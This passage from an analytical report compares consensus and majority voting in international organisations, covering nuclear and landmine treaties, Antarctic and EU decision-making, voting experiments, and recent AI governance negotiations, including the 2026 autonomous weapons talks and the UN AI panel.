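In September, Russia's foreign ministry repeated that the country was keeping its moratorium but would respond to American tests, and it blamed the United States for the treaty's failure to take effect, according to *Rusia ante preparativos de EE.UU. para ensayos nucleares* (2026) by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. At the end of that month, the United States set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada. *US says it conducted experiment* (Singh, 2026) reports that the aim was to get better at detecting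 small, concealed nuclear tests.

In October, the Arms Control Association said no state was openly violating the treaty. But the United States and Russia have each threatened to test in response to the other, and the United States claims other states have already begun testing. An unproven accusation could therefore be enough to end the moratoriums. Inspections might settle such a dispute, but China would have to ratify the treaty before anyone could use it to inspect a Chinese test site.

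### The 2017 prohibition of nuclear weapons

Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons tried to avoid both obstacles that had held up the test ban. They negotiated it in 2017 at a conference set up by the General Assembly, under rules that allowed voting. They also let it take effect after any 50 states ratified it.

A UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did most countries that rely on American nuclear protection. The Netherlands, a NATO member, took part because its parliament had asked the government to, and cast the only vote against.

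The treaty has been in force since January 2021. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It had 75 parties and a further 26 signatories by the end of November 2026, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Some governments that voted for the treaty, including Sweden and Switzerland, have not joined it.

The number of supporters is also a poor measure of the treaty's reach. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 33 of Asia's 45 states as parties, signatories or other supporters. The opponents include all five nuclear-armed states that it places in Asia: China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

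The world had almost 15,000 nuclear warheads when the conference voted and has a little over 12,000 now. Most of this reduction came from the United States and Russia dismantling retired warheads, and little of it is due to the treaty. China's arsenal has roughly doubled since 2017. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the president of the General Assembly expects the global stockpile to grow.

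The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed on a way to organise help for victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join the treaty.

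Consensus was easier to reach without the nuclear-armed states. Earlier in 2026, the review conference of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties include five nuclear-armed states, was the third in a row to end without a consensus outcome.

### Legal force and actual conduct

Most states with nuclear weapons observe the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty even though it has not entered into force, but none of them meets the requirements of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which is in force.

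| | Test ban | Prohibition treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on adoption | 158 to 3 | 122 to 1 |
| Ratifications needed | 44 named states | Any 50 states |
| Ratifications in 2026 | 179 | 75 |
| In force | No | Since 2021 |
| Conduct of the nuclear-armed states | Only North Korea has openly tested since 1998 | All nine keep their weapons |

The entry-into-force clauses explain the legal difference between the treaties, but not the difference in how nuclear-armed states have acted. Most of these states could give up testing without losing much, and each gained if its rivals did the same. The prohibition treaty would require them to give up weapons that they consider essential to their security, with no assurance that their rivals would disarm too.

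A clause like the prohibition treaty's would have brought the test ban into force long ago, but China, Russia and the United States would still be outside it. They would also have had less reason to sign, because the treaty could have bound them while their rivals stayed out. The test ban's stricter clause was meant to prevent this.

### Whether a ban can work before the possessors join

Supporters of the prohibition treaty do not expect the nuclear-armed states to join soon. They argue that a ban can first make the weapons less acceptable, as earlier bans did for chemical weapons and landmines. Voters in allied countries may then question their governments' policies, and banks and pension funds may stop financing the manufacturers. In their view, the treaty would affect other countries first and the nuclear-armed states later.

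Some investors have moved away from companies that make nuclear weapons. In January 2018, six months after the vote, the Dutch civil service pension fund ABP announced that it would stop investing in them, even though the Dutch government had voted against the treaty. But these companies get most of their revenue from government contracts, and other investors can buy the shares that a pension fund sells. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European funds have also faced pressure to invest more in defence. No nuclear-armed state has yet reduced its arsenal because of the treaty.

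The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines best supports the argument. Its backers also negotiated outside the Conference on Disarmament, under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

The treaty took effect in 1999 and eventually had more than 160 parties, which have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled antipersonnel mines. Legal trade in these mines almost stopped. Even the United States has barely used them since 1991, although that restraint began before the treaty and so cannot be entirely due to it.

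The norm has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine and used mines there on a large scale. The United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia and said they needed every available means of defence. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012.

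Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state's withdrawal does not take effect while it is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and several other parties objected that the treaty does not allow this.

About 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, but the withdrawals show how a powerful state outside a treaty can weaken its members' commitment. The five countries kept to the ban for years while they thought an attack was unlikely, and withdrew once a neighbour that had never joined became more threatening.

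The comparison also overstates what the nuclear treaty can achieve, because a landmine ban can work without every state. Clearing a field, or never mining it, saves lives there even if Russia goes on laying mines elsewhere. Many parties to the landmine ban gave up mines they owned, whereas none of the 75 parties to the nuclear treaty had nuclear weapons when they joined. South Africa had earlier built some and dismantled them. The parties' membership may discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but it removes none of the 12,000 warheads that exist.

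## Evidence across many organisations and from experiments

Famous disputes over refugee quotas and seabed mining show how a majority decision can fail. To find out how often this happens, researchers have compared many decisions, organisations and treaties, and have tested voting rules on paid volunteers. They know more about adoption than about implementation, partly because organisations publish their decisions, while governments have little reason to publicise their failures to implement them.

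### What passes by consensus in Antarctica

The states that govern Antarctica under a 1959 treaty decide by consensus, so any of them can block a binding measure. Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, examined 1,595 working papers that governments had submitted to the treaty's meetings since 1991. Of these, 366 clearly proposed either revising an existing arrangement, such as the management plan for a protected site, or creating a new one, and they compared these two groups.

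| | Revisions | New arrangements | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted at the first meeting | 80% | 38% | 28 points (17 to 41) |
| Adopted within two meetings | 97% | 83% | 10 points (1 to 20) |

The adjusted gap allows for differences in period, subject and route through the agenda, and the brackets give the 95% margin of error. The second row covers only the proposals whose later history is known. When van Elteren and Kleshnina classified these proposals in two other ways, the later gap fell to about 8 or 5 points, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. Consensus therefore seems to delay new arrangements, but the evidence that it prevents them is weak.

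Counting only rejections would miss most of the difficulty in adopting new proposals, because governments rarely rejected one outright. Only 7% appear in the meeting records as not agreed. Another 30% were postponed or sent elsewhere for more work, and governments agreed on a further 24% without adopting a formal measure.

The reversion rule may explain part of the gap. If a revision fails, the old plan usually stays in force, so a government gains little by blocking a small change to something it has already accepted. But the treaty system requires regular reviews of management plans, which produce many routine revisions. New proposals may also be more ambitious, and governments can revise only arrangements they have already managed to adopt.

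In 2022, every member of the treaty's environmental committee except China supported special protection for the emperor penguin. Governments have still not agreed to it. In 2025, however, China co-sponsored a plan that updated a 2008 measure, and the meeting adopted it. That plan covered only one penguin colony, at Amanda Bay, whereas the earlier proposal would have protected the whole species.

Supporters of a new measure can also weaken it until the objectors accept it, as Underdal's law would predict. This worked for a marine reserve in the Ross Sea, which governments proposed in 2012 and adopted in 2016 after changing the plan to satisfy first China and then Russia. The sponsors of a reserve off East Antarctica also cut their plan, from seven areas to three by 2015, but it had still not been adopted ten years later.

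### Why a consensus decision does not reveal who agreed

A government that does not block a proposal may support it openly or stand aside without comment. Van Elteren and Kleshnina use a simple model to separate the reasons for standing aside. A government may mildly favour the proposal but see no benefit in saying so. It may mildly oppose it but gain nothing from a veto. Or it may want to block the proposal but fear that the others would cooperate less with it afterwards. In the last case it stands aside if

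G ≤ βL,

where G is its immediate gain from blocking, L is the future cooperation it would lose, and β is the weight it gives to the next round of talks. If G is 2 and βL is 3, the government lets the proposal pass. If βL falls to 1, it vetoes the same proposal, although its opinion of it has not changed.

The official record of a consensus decision is the same whether every government actively supported it or some stood aside. Suppose a researcher studies 100 such decisions and finds documents showing that at least one government stood aside in 10 of them and that every government actively supported another 15. The true share in which at least one government stood aside could be anything from 10% to 85%. Without those documents, it could be anything from zero to 100%.

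This makes it hard to compare implementation under consensus and majority voting. A government that stood aside only to protect its other interests is not formally a dissenter, but it has much the same reason as a dissenter to neglect the decision later. A vote records at least some opponents by name, whereas under consensus a researcher may mistake the same reluctance for agreement and then blame poor implementation on a lack of money or staff.

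The fear of losing future cooperation may also be weaker than it appears. In another version of the model, two governments take turns making proposals, and an objector loses 0.5 if it vetoes. Without any threat, the objector accepts a proposal that leaves it up to 0.5 worse off. If it expects a veto to end all useful cooperation, it accepts a loss of up to 0.5 × (1 + δ), which is 0.9 when the discount factor δ is 0.8.

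To carry out that threat, the proposer would have to offer only empty texts from then on. It could do better by offering a modest text that leaves the objector 0.5 worse off, which the objector would accept. An objector that foresees this has no reason to accept a loss of 0.9 in the first place. The ability to compromise makes agreement easier to reach after a dispute but limits how much anyone can demand. Maggi and Morelli's threat to end cooperation has the same weakness.

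### How much organisations decide

When states replace their individual vetoes with some form of majority voting, researchers call this pooling. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, distinguish pooling from delegation, in which states give authority to an independent body such as a secretariat or a court. An organisation can have a lot of pooling and little delegation, or the reverse.

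Early evidence did not clearly confirm the expectation that more pooling makes decisions easier to adopt. In *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, Sommerer and Tallberg compared 20 organisations and found that the decision rule had no clear effect by itself, but that conflicting interests reduced the number of decisions most under unanimity. This makes sense if a veto matters only when a member wants to use it.

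In later work with other colleagues, they extended the comparison to 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011. They compared each organisation with its own past, because comparing total decisions would mostly show how much work each one has. The EU adopts hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission only about a dozen. On their long-term index, a score of 1 means that an organisation is as productive as it was on average in all earlier years.

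Organisations with more pooling became more productive in the long run. Pooling scores are low where every state has a veto and high where simple majorities decide. An increase in pooling from 0.12 to 0.37, roughly from the bottom quarter of the organisations to the top quarter, was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the productivity index. The EU's Lisbon Treaty of 2009 extended majority voting and raised the EU's pooling score from 0.22 to 0.27. The model predicted that the EU's productivity index would rise by 0.05, and it rose by 0.04 from 2010 to 2011, or about 120 more decisions.

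The benefit came sooner in organisations that already voted a lot. They adopted more decisions soon after they extended voting further, as the African Union did after 2004. In organisations that mostly relied on consensus, similar reforms were associated with a short-term fall in decisions adopted. Members may need time to get used to outvoting each other, or may keep seeking consensus despite the new rule. The long-term effect was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis, including one that did not adjust for worldwide events such as the 2009 recession.

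A count of decisions gives a minor resolution the same weight as a major one. An organisation could raise its count by splitting each decision in two or by adopting many that its members ignore. The comparison supports the claim that majority voting helps organisations act, but it does not measure how ambitious their decisions are or whether members implement them.

### Whether EU governments carry out laws they opposed

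The European Union is the best place to study implementation by outvoted governments. Many of its laws are directives, which set a goal and a deadline and leave each government to pass its own national law, a step called transposition. All members face the same deadline and court, so researchers can compare how governments that supported a directive and governments that opposed it implemented it.

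A government that failed to get its way in EU negotiations could still resist a directive by transposing it late or incorrectly. Falkner and colleagues (2004) looked for such "opposition through the backdoor" in the implementation of EU labour law. They found cases of it, but governments also often failed to comply with directives they had not opposed. Some ministries lacked staff, some misunderstood what a directive required, and some governments delayed transposition because of an unrelated domestic dispute.

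In *The paradox of compliance*, Thomson, Torenvlied and Arregui (2007) compared two explanations for poor compliance with directives. The first is that a government has a reason to deviate if a directive differs from what it wanted, but less need to break the law if the directive leaves it plenty of choice. The second is that some states may comply badly with every directive because of how they are governed. The researchers examined delays and formal infringements separately, because a government can pass a faulty law on time or a correct one late.

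Thomson (2010) described the findings of such studies as mixed, and pointed out that most of the research ignored the role of the European Commission and used measures that were too broad. A directive can contain dozens of provisions, and a government may dislike only one of them. If it transposes the others correctly, an overall score for the directive could hide the connection between the government's opposition and its later conduct. Thomson therefore compared governments' positions and their later conduct provision by provision.

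Opposition is also hard to observe. Van Elteren and Kleshnina cite research by Novak, who found that European ministers sometimes avoid recording their opposition so that voters will not blame them for losing. If a study counts such a government as a supporter and the government later transposes the directive badly, the study will underestimate the effect of opposition on implementation.

Governments miss deadlines too often for opposition to be the main reason. Koenig and Luetgert (2009) cite a finding that the Netherlands missed the deadline for 58% of the directives adopted between 1995 and 1998, and the Dutch government is unlikely to have opposed most of them. Researchers looking for an effect of opposition must therefore distinguish it from a large amount of delay with other causes.

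Records of infringements have a different problem, because the Commission chooses which cases to pursue. In Koenig and Maeder's (2014) model, the Commission needs support from other governments to enforce a law successfully. If too many of them also dislike the law, it expects to fail and does not start a case. Some of the least popular laws would then have the fewest recorded infringements. Slovakia, for example, left most of its relocation quota unfilled, but the Commission never sued it, so it would appear compliant in a count of court cases.

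Even a clear finding from the EU would be hard to apply to other organisations, because the EU has courts and fines to enforce its directives. If EU states that opposed a directive implement it about as well as those that supported it, outvoted states in an organisation without courts or fines might still comply much less.

### Treaty effects and enforcement

In 2022, Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest review of whether treaties work. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman explains that the team went through 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. They combined the results of the 82 better studies and found that trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, shipping and security did not, on average, have detectable effects.

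In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only treaty design choice the review linked to better results outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. According to its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team planned the comparison of enforcement mechanisms before seeing the results, so the finding is less likely to be a chance pattern.

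This result favours Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, who thought that clear rules, information and help usually did more than punishment. But the timing of the effects points the other way. They were largest when researchers measured them from signature, much smaller from ratification, and disappeared from entry into force. The review suggests that governments may change their behaviour because of the negotiations and the expectations these create, rather than the legal obligation. Governments might also sign a treaty when they are already changing course, in which case the treaty explains less of the change.

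The review compared negotiating forums by size, not by voting rule, and found that larger forums tended to produce treaties with smaller effects. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because a consensus text gets weaker as it accommodates more countries. This fits Underdal's law, since a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant state. However, large UN forums also handle subjects such as human rights, where governments have little direct reason to punish another country's violations, so a majority vote in the same forum might not have made the treaties more effective.

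Enforcement clauses raise a similar doubt. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, so treaties with penalties would show better results even if the penalties did nothing. The analysis also covered only 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist, Poirier told Nautilus, and researchers do not choose which ones to study at random.

Some health researchers are more hopeful about agreements without penalties. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, an article about the World Health Organization's 2025 pandemic agreement, cites research in which mechanisms other than penalties secured compliance even with "soft" international law. It recommends checking governments' own reports against independent reviews. But it also says that critics regularly question the reliability of governments' existing reports on their readiness for health emergencies.

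### Experiments with binding and partly binding votes

In an experiment, researchers can assign people to different voting rules, which nobody can do with real states. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) reports such an experiment. Each group of five people shared a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

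An individual always did best by taking 20 units, since only later groups benefited from restraint. The researchers started 20 pools under each of three rules. Under the first, each person chose how much to take. Under the second, all five people proposed an amount and each received the median (middle) proposal. Under the third, the median proposal bound only three people, and the other two took as much as they liked without learning the result.

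| | No vote | Vote binds three of five | Vote binds all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First groups that saved the pool | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| All groups that saved the pool | 6% | 32% | 100% |

The second row counts a group as a failure if an earlier group had already emptied its pool, so failures accumulate over time. A pool with a 70% chance of surviving each group has a 17% chance of surviving five in a row. Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games by redrawing the choices that participants had made. In these simulations, 84% of pools survived 15 groups if the vote bound everyone, and 1.5% survived if it bound three of the five participants.

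Even without a vote, about 68% of people took 10 units or fewer, but one greedy person could ruin the pool for everyone. Suppose each cooperative person takes 10 units and each greedy person takes 20. If 68% of people are cooperative, only about 15% of five-person groups have no greedy members, but about 81% have a cooperative majority, which is enough under a binding vote. Voting also made people more cooperative, probably because they no longer feared that others would take advantage of them. With a vote, 88% proposed 10 units or fewer, and at that level 99% of groups would have a cooperative majority.

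A binding vote still saved the pool in 71% to 94% of groups when the researchers made restraint more costly or the future less certain. But it worked only because most participants cared about the strangers who would come after them. A selfish majority would have voted to empty the pool, and the vote would have forced the cooperative minority to go along. Among states, too, a binding majority vote helps only if the majority wants the better outcome.

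Hauser and colleagues compare the partly binding vote to the Kyoto Protocol and conclude that such votes have little power. This slightly overstates the result, because the partly binding vote saved more than three times as many pools as no vote in the first round, and five times as many overall. Its weakness also depends on the design of the game, in which one or two people could destroy the whole pool. If each unit left in the pool had been useful by itself, restraint by three people would have achieved something whatever the other two did.

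The two unbound players also differ from outvoted governments. They took no part in the vote, did not know what the others had decided and faced no consequences for ignoring it. An outvoted government knows the decision and dislikes it, which should make it less cooperative, but it may also face pressure to comply. The participants were Americans recruited online who could earn up to $1 on top of a 50-cent fee, while a minister has to consider voters, parliament and industries.

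An earlier experiment by Kroll, Cherry and Shogren, *Voting, Punishment, and Public Goods* (2007), came closer to the position of sovereign states because it included votes that participants could ignore. Voting alone did not increase contributions to a common fund. Contributions rose significantly when participants could also pay to punish those who broke the agreement. Punishment used up some of the gains, but groups still did better than with a vote alone. In Hauser's experiment, the vote worked without punishment because the computer carried out the decision.

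Van Elteren and Kleshnina used computer simulations to study consensus without outside enforcement. Two programs took turns proposing a modest or a demanding measure, and the program not proposing could support it, stand aside or veto it. Each program learned from its payoffs over two million rounds. In one setting, where the relationship was very likely to continue, pairs reached agreement in 95% of the final rounds.

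The researchers then checked whether either program could have gained by changing its behaviour. In 89% of pairs, neither could have gained in the situations that normally arose. But only 0.3% of pairs passed when the check covered every possible situation, including those that follow a dispute. The programs agreed so often that they had hardly learned how to respond to disagreement. With more optimistic starting assumptions, they agreed less often, in 77% of rounds, but 38% to 39% of pairs passed the full check.

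The simulation does not represent any real organisation, and its results depended heavily on the starting assumptions. It still gives a reason not to treat a long run of agreements as proof that members would keep cooperating after a serious conflict. WTO members, for example, had appointed appeal judges by consensus for years before one government refused to agree.

### How the choice of rules distorts the evidence

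Comparing compliance under unanimity with compliance under majority voting may not show which rule works better, because states choose their rules and may do so partly according to how much compliance they expect. In Maggi and Morelli's model, for example, members adopt majority voting only if they expect those who lose the vote to carry out the result.

Blake and Payton also estimated how the choice depends on circumstances. Each estimate below is for one characteristic, with the others held constant.

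| Characteristic | Estimated effect on the founding rule |
|---|---|
| Development bank or fund | Weighted voting 76 points more likely |
| Commodity organisation | Weighted voting 30 points more likely |
| Major power among the founders | Weighted voting 8 points more likely |
| Security organisation | Unanimity 48 points more likely |
| Other economic organisation | Unanimity 36 points more likely |

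Organisations with more founders were also less likely to choose unanimity. The chance was about 50% with five founders, about 25% with 15, and almost zero with more than 40. Blake and Payton argue that large groups avoid unanimity because at least one member would probably block any proposal. States keep a veto over security because a bad decision could threaten their survival, and banks give more votes to the countries whose money they need.

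All these characteristics can affect compliance directly. A bank can refuse a new loan to a government that broke the terms of its last one, whatever voting rule the bank's directors use. Weighted voting might then appear to produce high compliance that is actually due to the threat of losing money. Blake and Payton expect weighted voting to weaken compliance among members with few votes, but point out that powerful members can often pay them to comply or threaten them if they don't.

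An invented example shows how a simple comparison can mislead. Suppose there are 100 routine agreements and 100 sensitive ones, and majority voting lowers compliance by 10 percentage points in both groups. States use majority voting for 80 of the routine agreements but 20 of the sensitive ones.

| | Compliance under unanimity | Compliance under majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Routine agreements | 90% (20 agreements) | 80% (80 agreements) |
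| Sensitive agreements | 60% (80 agreements) | 50% (20 agreements) |
| Average of all agreements | 66% | 74% |

Compliance looks 8 points better overall under majority voting, although majority voting makes it worse in every kind of agreement. Majority voting can also look worse than it is. Large organisations choose it more often, and if they find compliance harder to monitor, researchers will mistake an effect of size for an effect of the voting rule. Researchers can correct for features they can measure, such as size and subject, but not easily for what governments privately expected when they chose the rule.

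Compliance figures can also miss dissatisfied states that have left an organisation. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that founding treaties tend to contain either veto rights or exit clauses, because each protects states from decisions they dislike. A body that votes by majority is therefore more likely to have an exit clause. Japan's commercial whaling, for example, does not count as a breach of the moratorium, because Japan has left the whaling commission. After such departures, compliance among the remaining members could rise even as the agreement achieved less.

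Comparing one organisation before and after it changes its decision rule is better, because its subject matter and most of its members stay the same. But states may extend majority voting only after they have come to trust each other, and that trust could itself improve compliance. Comparing governments that supported a single EU directive with those that opposed it avoids this problem, because the same rule applied to both. This can show whether being outvoted makes a government less likely to comply, but not how well the same government would have complied with the weaker directive that unanimity might have produced.

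Decisions that members did not foresee when they accepted a voting rule are especially useful evidence. EU governments agreed to majority voting on emergency asylum measures years before anyone proposed compulsory refugee quotas, so they could not have chosen the rule with quotas in mind. The refusal of some outvoted governments to carry out the 2015 quotas is therefore better evidence of how outvoted states behave than a decision whose opponents had expected to lose and planned for it. However, such unforeseen decisions are rare, and resistance to the quotas was unusually strong.

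## Decision rules in AI negotiations so far

It is too early to know whether states will comply with AI agreements for long, but governments have tried several ways of adopting them. They decide by consensus in the talks on autonomous weapons, and they voted on who should sit on a UN scientific panel. At the Council of Europe, they wrote a treaty partly to suit states that had no vote there. At AI summits, each government decides for itself whether to sign.

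### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its 128 parties can add protocols on new types of weapons, and it has five so far. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

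A protocol binds only the parties that consent to it, so a state that opposes a ban on autonomous weapons could stay out instead of blocking it. But if most countries accepted the ban, that state might find the weapons harder to export or to use alongside its allies. A government that expects this has a reason to stop the others from adopting a text, as the United States tried to do with the shipping rules.

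This forum has adopted a ban by consensus before. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, and the United States, Russia and China all joined it later. No army depended on such lasers, so they were easy to give up. Governments expect much more from autonomous weapons. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calling drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". People still control most of the drones in use, however.

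The UN General Assembly can vote on autonomous weapons but cannot bind states. It adopted its first resolution on them in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and others by 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states supported the latest resolution, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. These votes have led to a report by the Secretary-General and two days of consultations in New York.

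The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third. Its change of position barely affected the majority in New York, but it made agreement harder in Geneva, where the CCW's parties meet and a single objection can block a decision.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to review the convention. In September they had agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. At the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led an effort to start negotiating a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating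 one.

The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over whether the EU, an observer, could speak. Adopting an agenda also required consensus, so the parties never formally adopted one and held the whole week's talks informally. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the main proposal changed during the week.

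| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
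| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had supported the first version. Russia still objected to the version on the screen at 2:00 because it contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

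A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will then decide, again by consensus, whether to make it binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the decision a "significant step forward" in a statement reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

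Underdal's law predicts an outcome close to this one, but the final text goes slightly further than the least ambitious proposal. The United States had asked for five years of talks on optional guidelines but accepted two years of drafting that could still lead to a binding protocol. The reversion rule may explain this. If the conference had decided nothing, the experts would have had no new mandate, and supporters of a treaty would have had a stronger reason to negotiate somewhere else. The United States and Russia may have preferred a weak process in which each keeps a veto to that outcome.

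There are no rules to implement yet, and governments continue to develop autonomous weapons. The Pentagon began setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and campaigners say that armies have already tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza.

### The case for moving to a forum that votes

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could take a text to the General Assembly, as supporters of the test ban did, or hold their own conference. They appear to make up more than two thirds of the CCW's parties (two thirds is 86 states), if all 98 states in the campaigners' count are parties and would vote for a treaty.

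Governments have left the CCW for another forum before. Its parties could not agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway then started separate talks, known as the Oslo Process, and 107 states adopted a ban in May 2008. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, told Deen that supporters of rules on autonomous weapons are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW too. He expects their decision to depend on the results of the drafting in 2027 and 2028.

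The cluster munitions ban also shows the possible drawbacks of such a move. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine from 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025 because it feared a Russian attack.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same weaknesses. It would do some good even without the major military powers, since one fewer army would use the weapons for each country that gave them up. But a party that expected to fight an enemy with such weapons would have the same reason to leave as Lithuania. Violations might also be harder to detect, because a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

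Moving the talks out of Geneva would probably produce a stronger text that fewer of the states most likely to use the weapons would join. The possibility of a move could also help the talks in Geneva, because Russia and the United States would lose their veto if supporters left.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025, in a resolution that it adopted without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting to discuss policy. Neither body can impose rules, and the panel may not prescribe policies. The resolution excludes military uses of AI.

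These limits made the resolution easier to accept, but the lack of a vote did not mean that every government supported it. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A researcher who looked only at the August decision would have missed this opposition. Van Elteren and Kleshnina found this problem with consensus records.

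The opposition became visible in February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. The Secretary-General had recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States objected to the panel's creation and asked for a recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

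WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China. Of the General Assembly's 193 members, 72 did not vote. The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, regretted that such an important matter was put to a vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

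The vote settled the matter because the panel can work without the United States and Paraguay, the two countries that voted against the appointments. Its members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and can write their reports even if the American government objects. The appointments did not require either country to do anything, so neither can breach them as Hungary breached the refugee quotas.

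The United States can still make the panel less useful. Many leading AI companies are American and have unpublished information about their models. The government could discourage them from sharing it, which would be hard to detect from outside because companies often have commercial reasons for secrecy too. It could also reduce its payments to the UN.

The Global Dialogue depends even less on unanimous support, because governments can attend and disagree without accepting anything. The resolution scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. High attendance would show interest, but observers would have to check national laws and budgets to see whether any government had acted on the discussions.

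### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 its ministers adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, a convention meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires governments to apply their existing commitments in these areas to AI, for example by letting people challenge decisions AI systems make about them.

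Only the 46 members could vote in the committee that drafted the treaty. The United States, Canada and Japan took part as observers. But the United States and the European Commission dominated the negotiations, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with people involved. The Commission negotiated for the EU's 27 members.

The negotiators disagreed most about private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with an option for states to exempt them. The United States insisted on the reverse, because Congress had not decided how to regulate private AI. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position, and it prevailed. The treaty covers public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. Each state chooses how to deal with other companies and must explain its choice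 when it ratifies.

On national security, the two sides took the opposite positions. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had just excluded national security from the EU's AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States gave way, and the final text exempts national security activities, on the understanding that governments will still respect international law and human rights.

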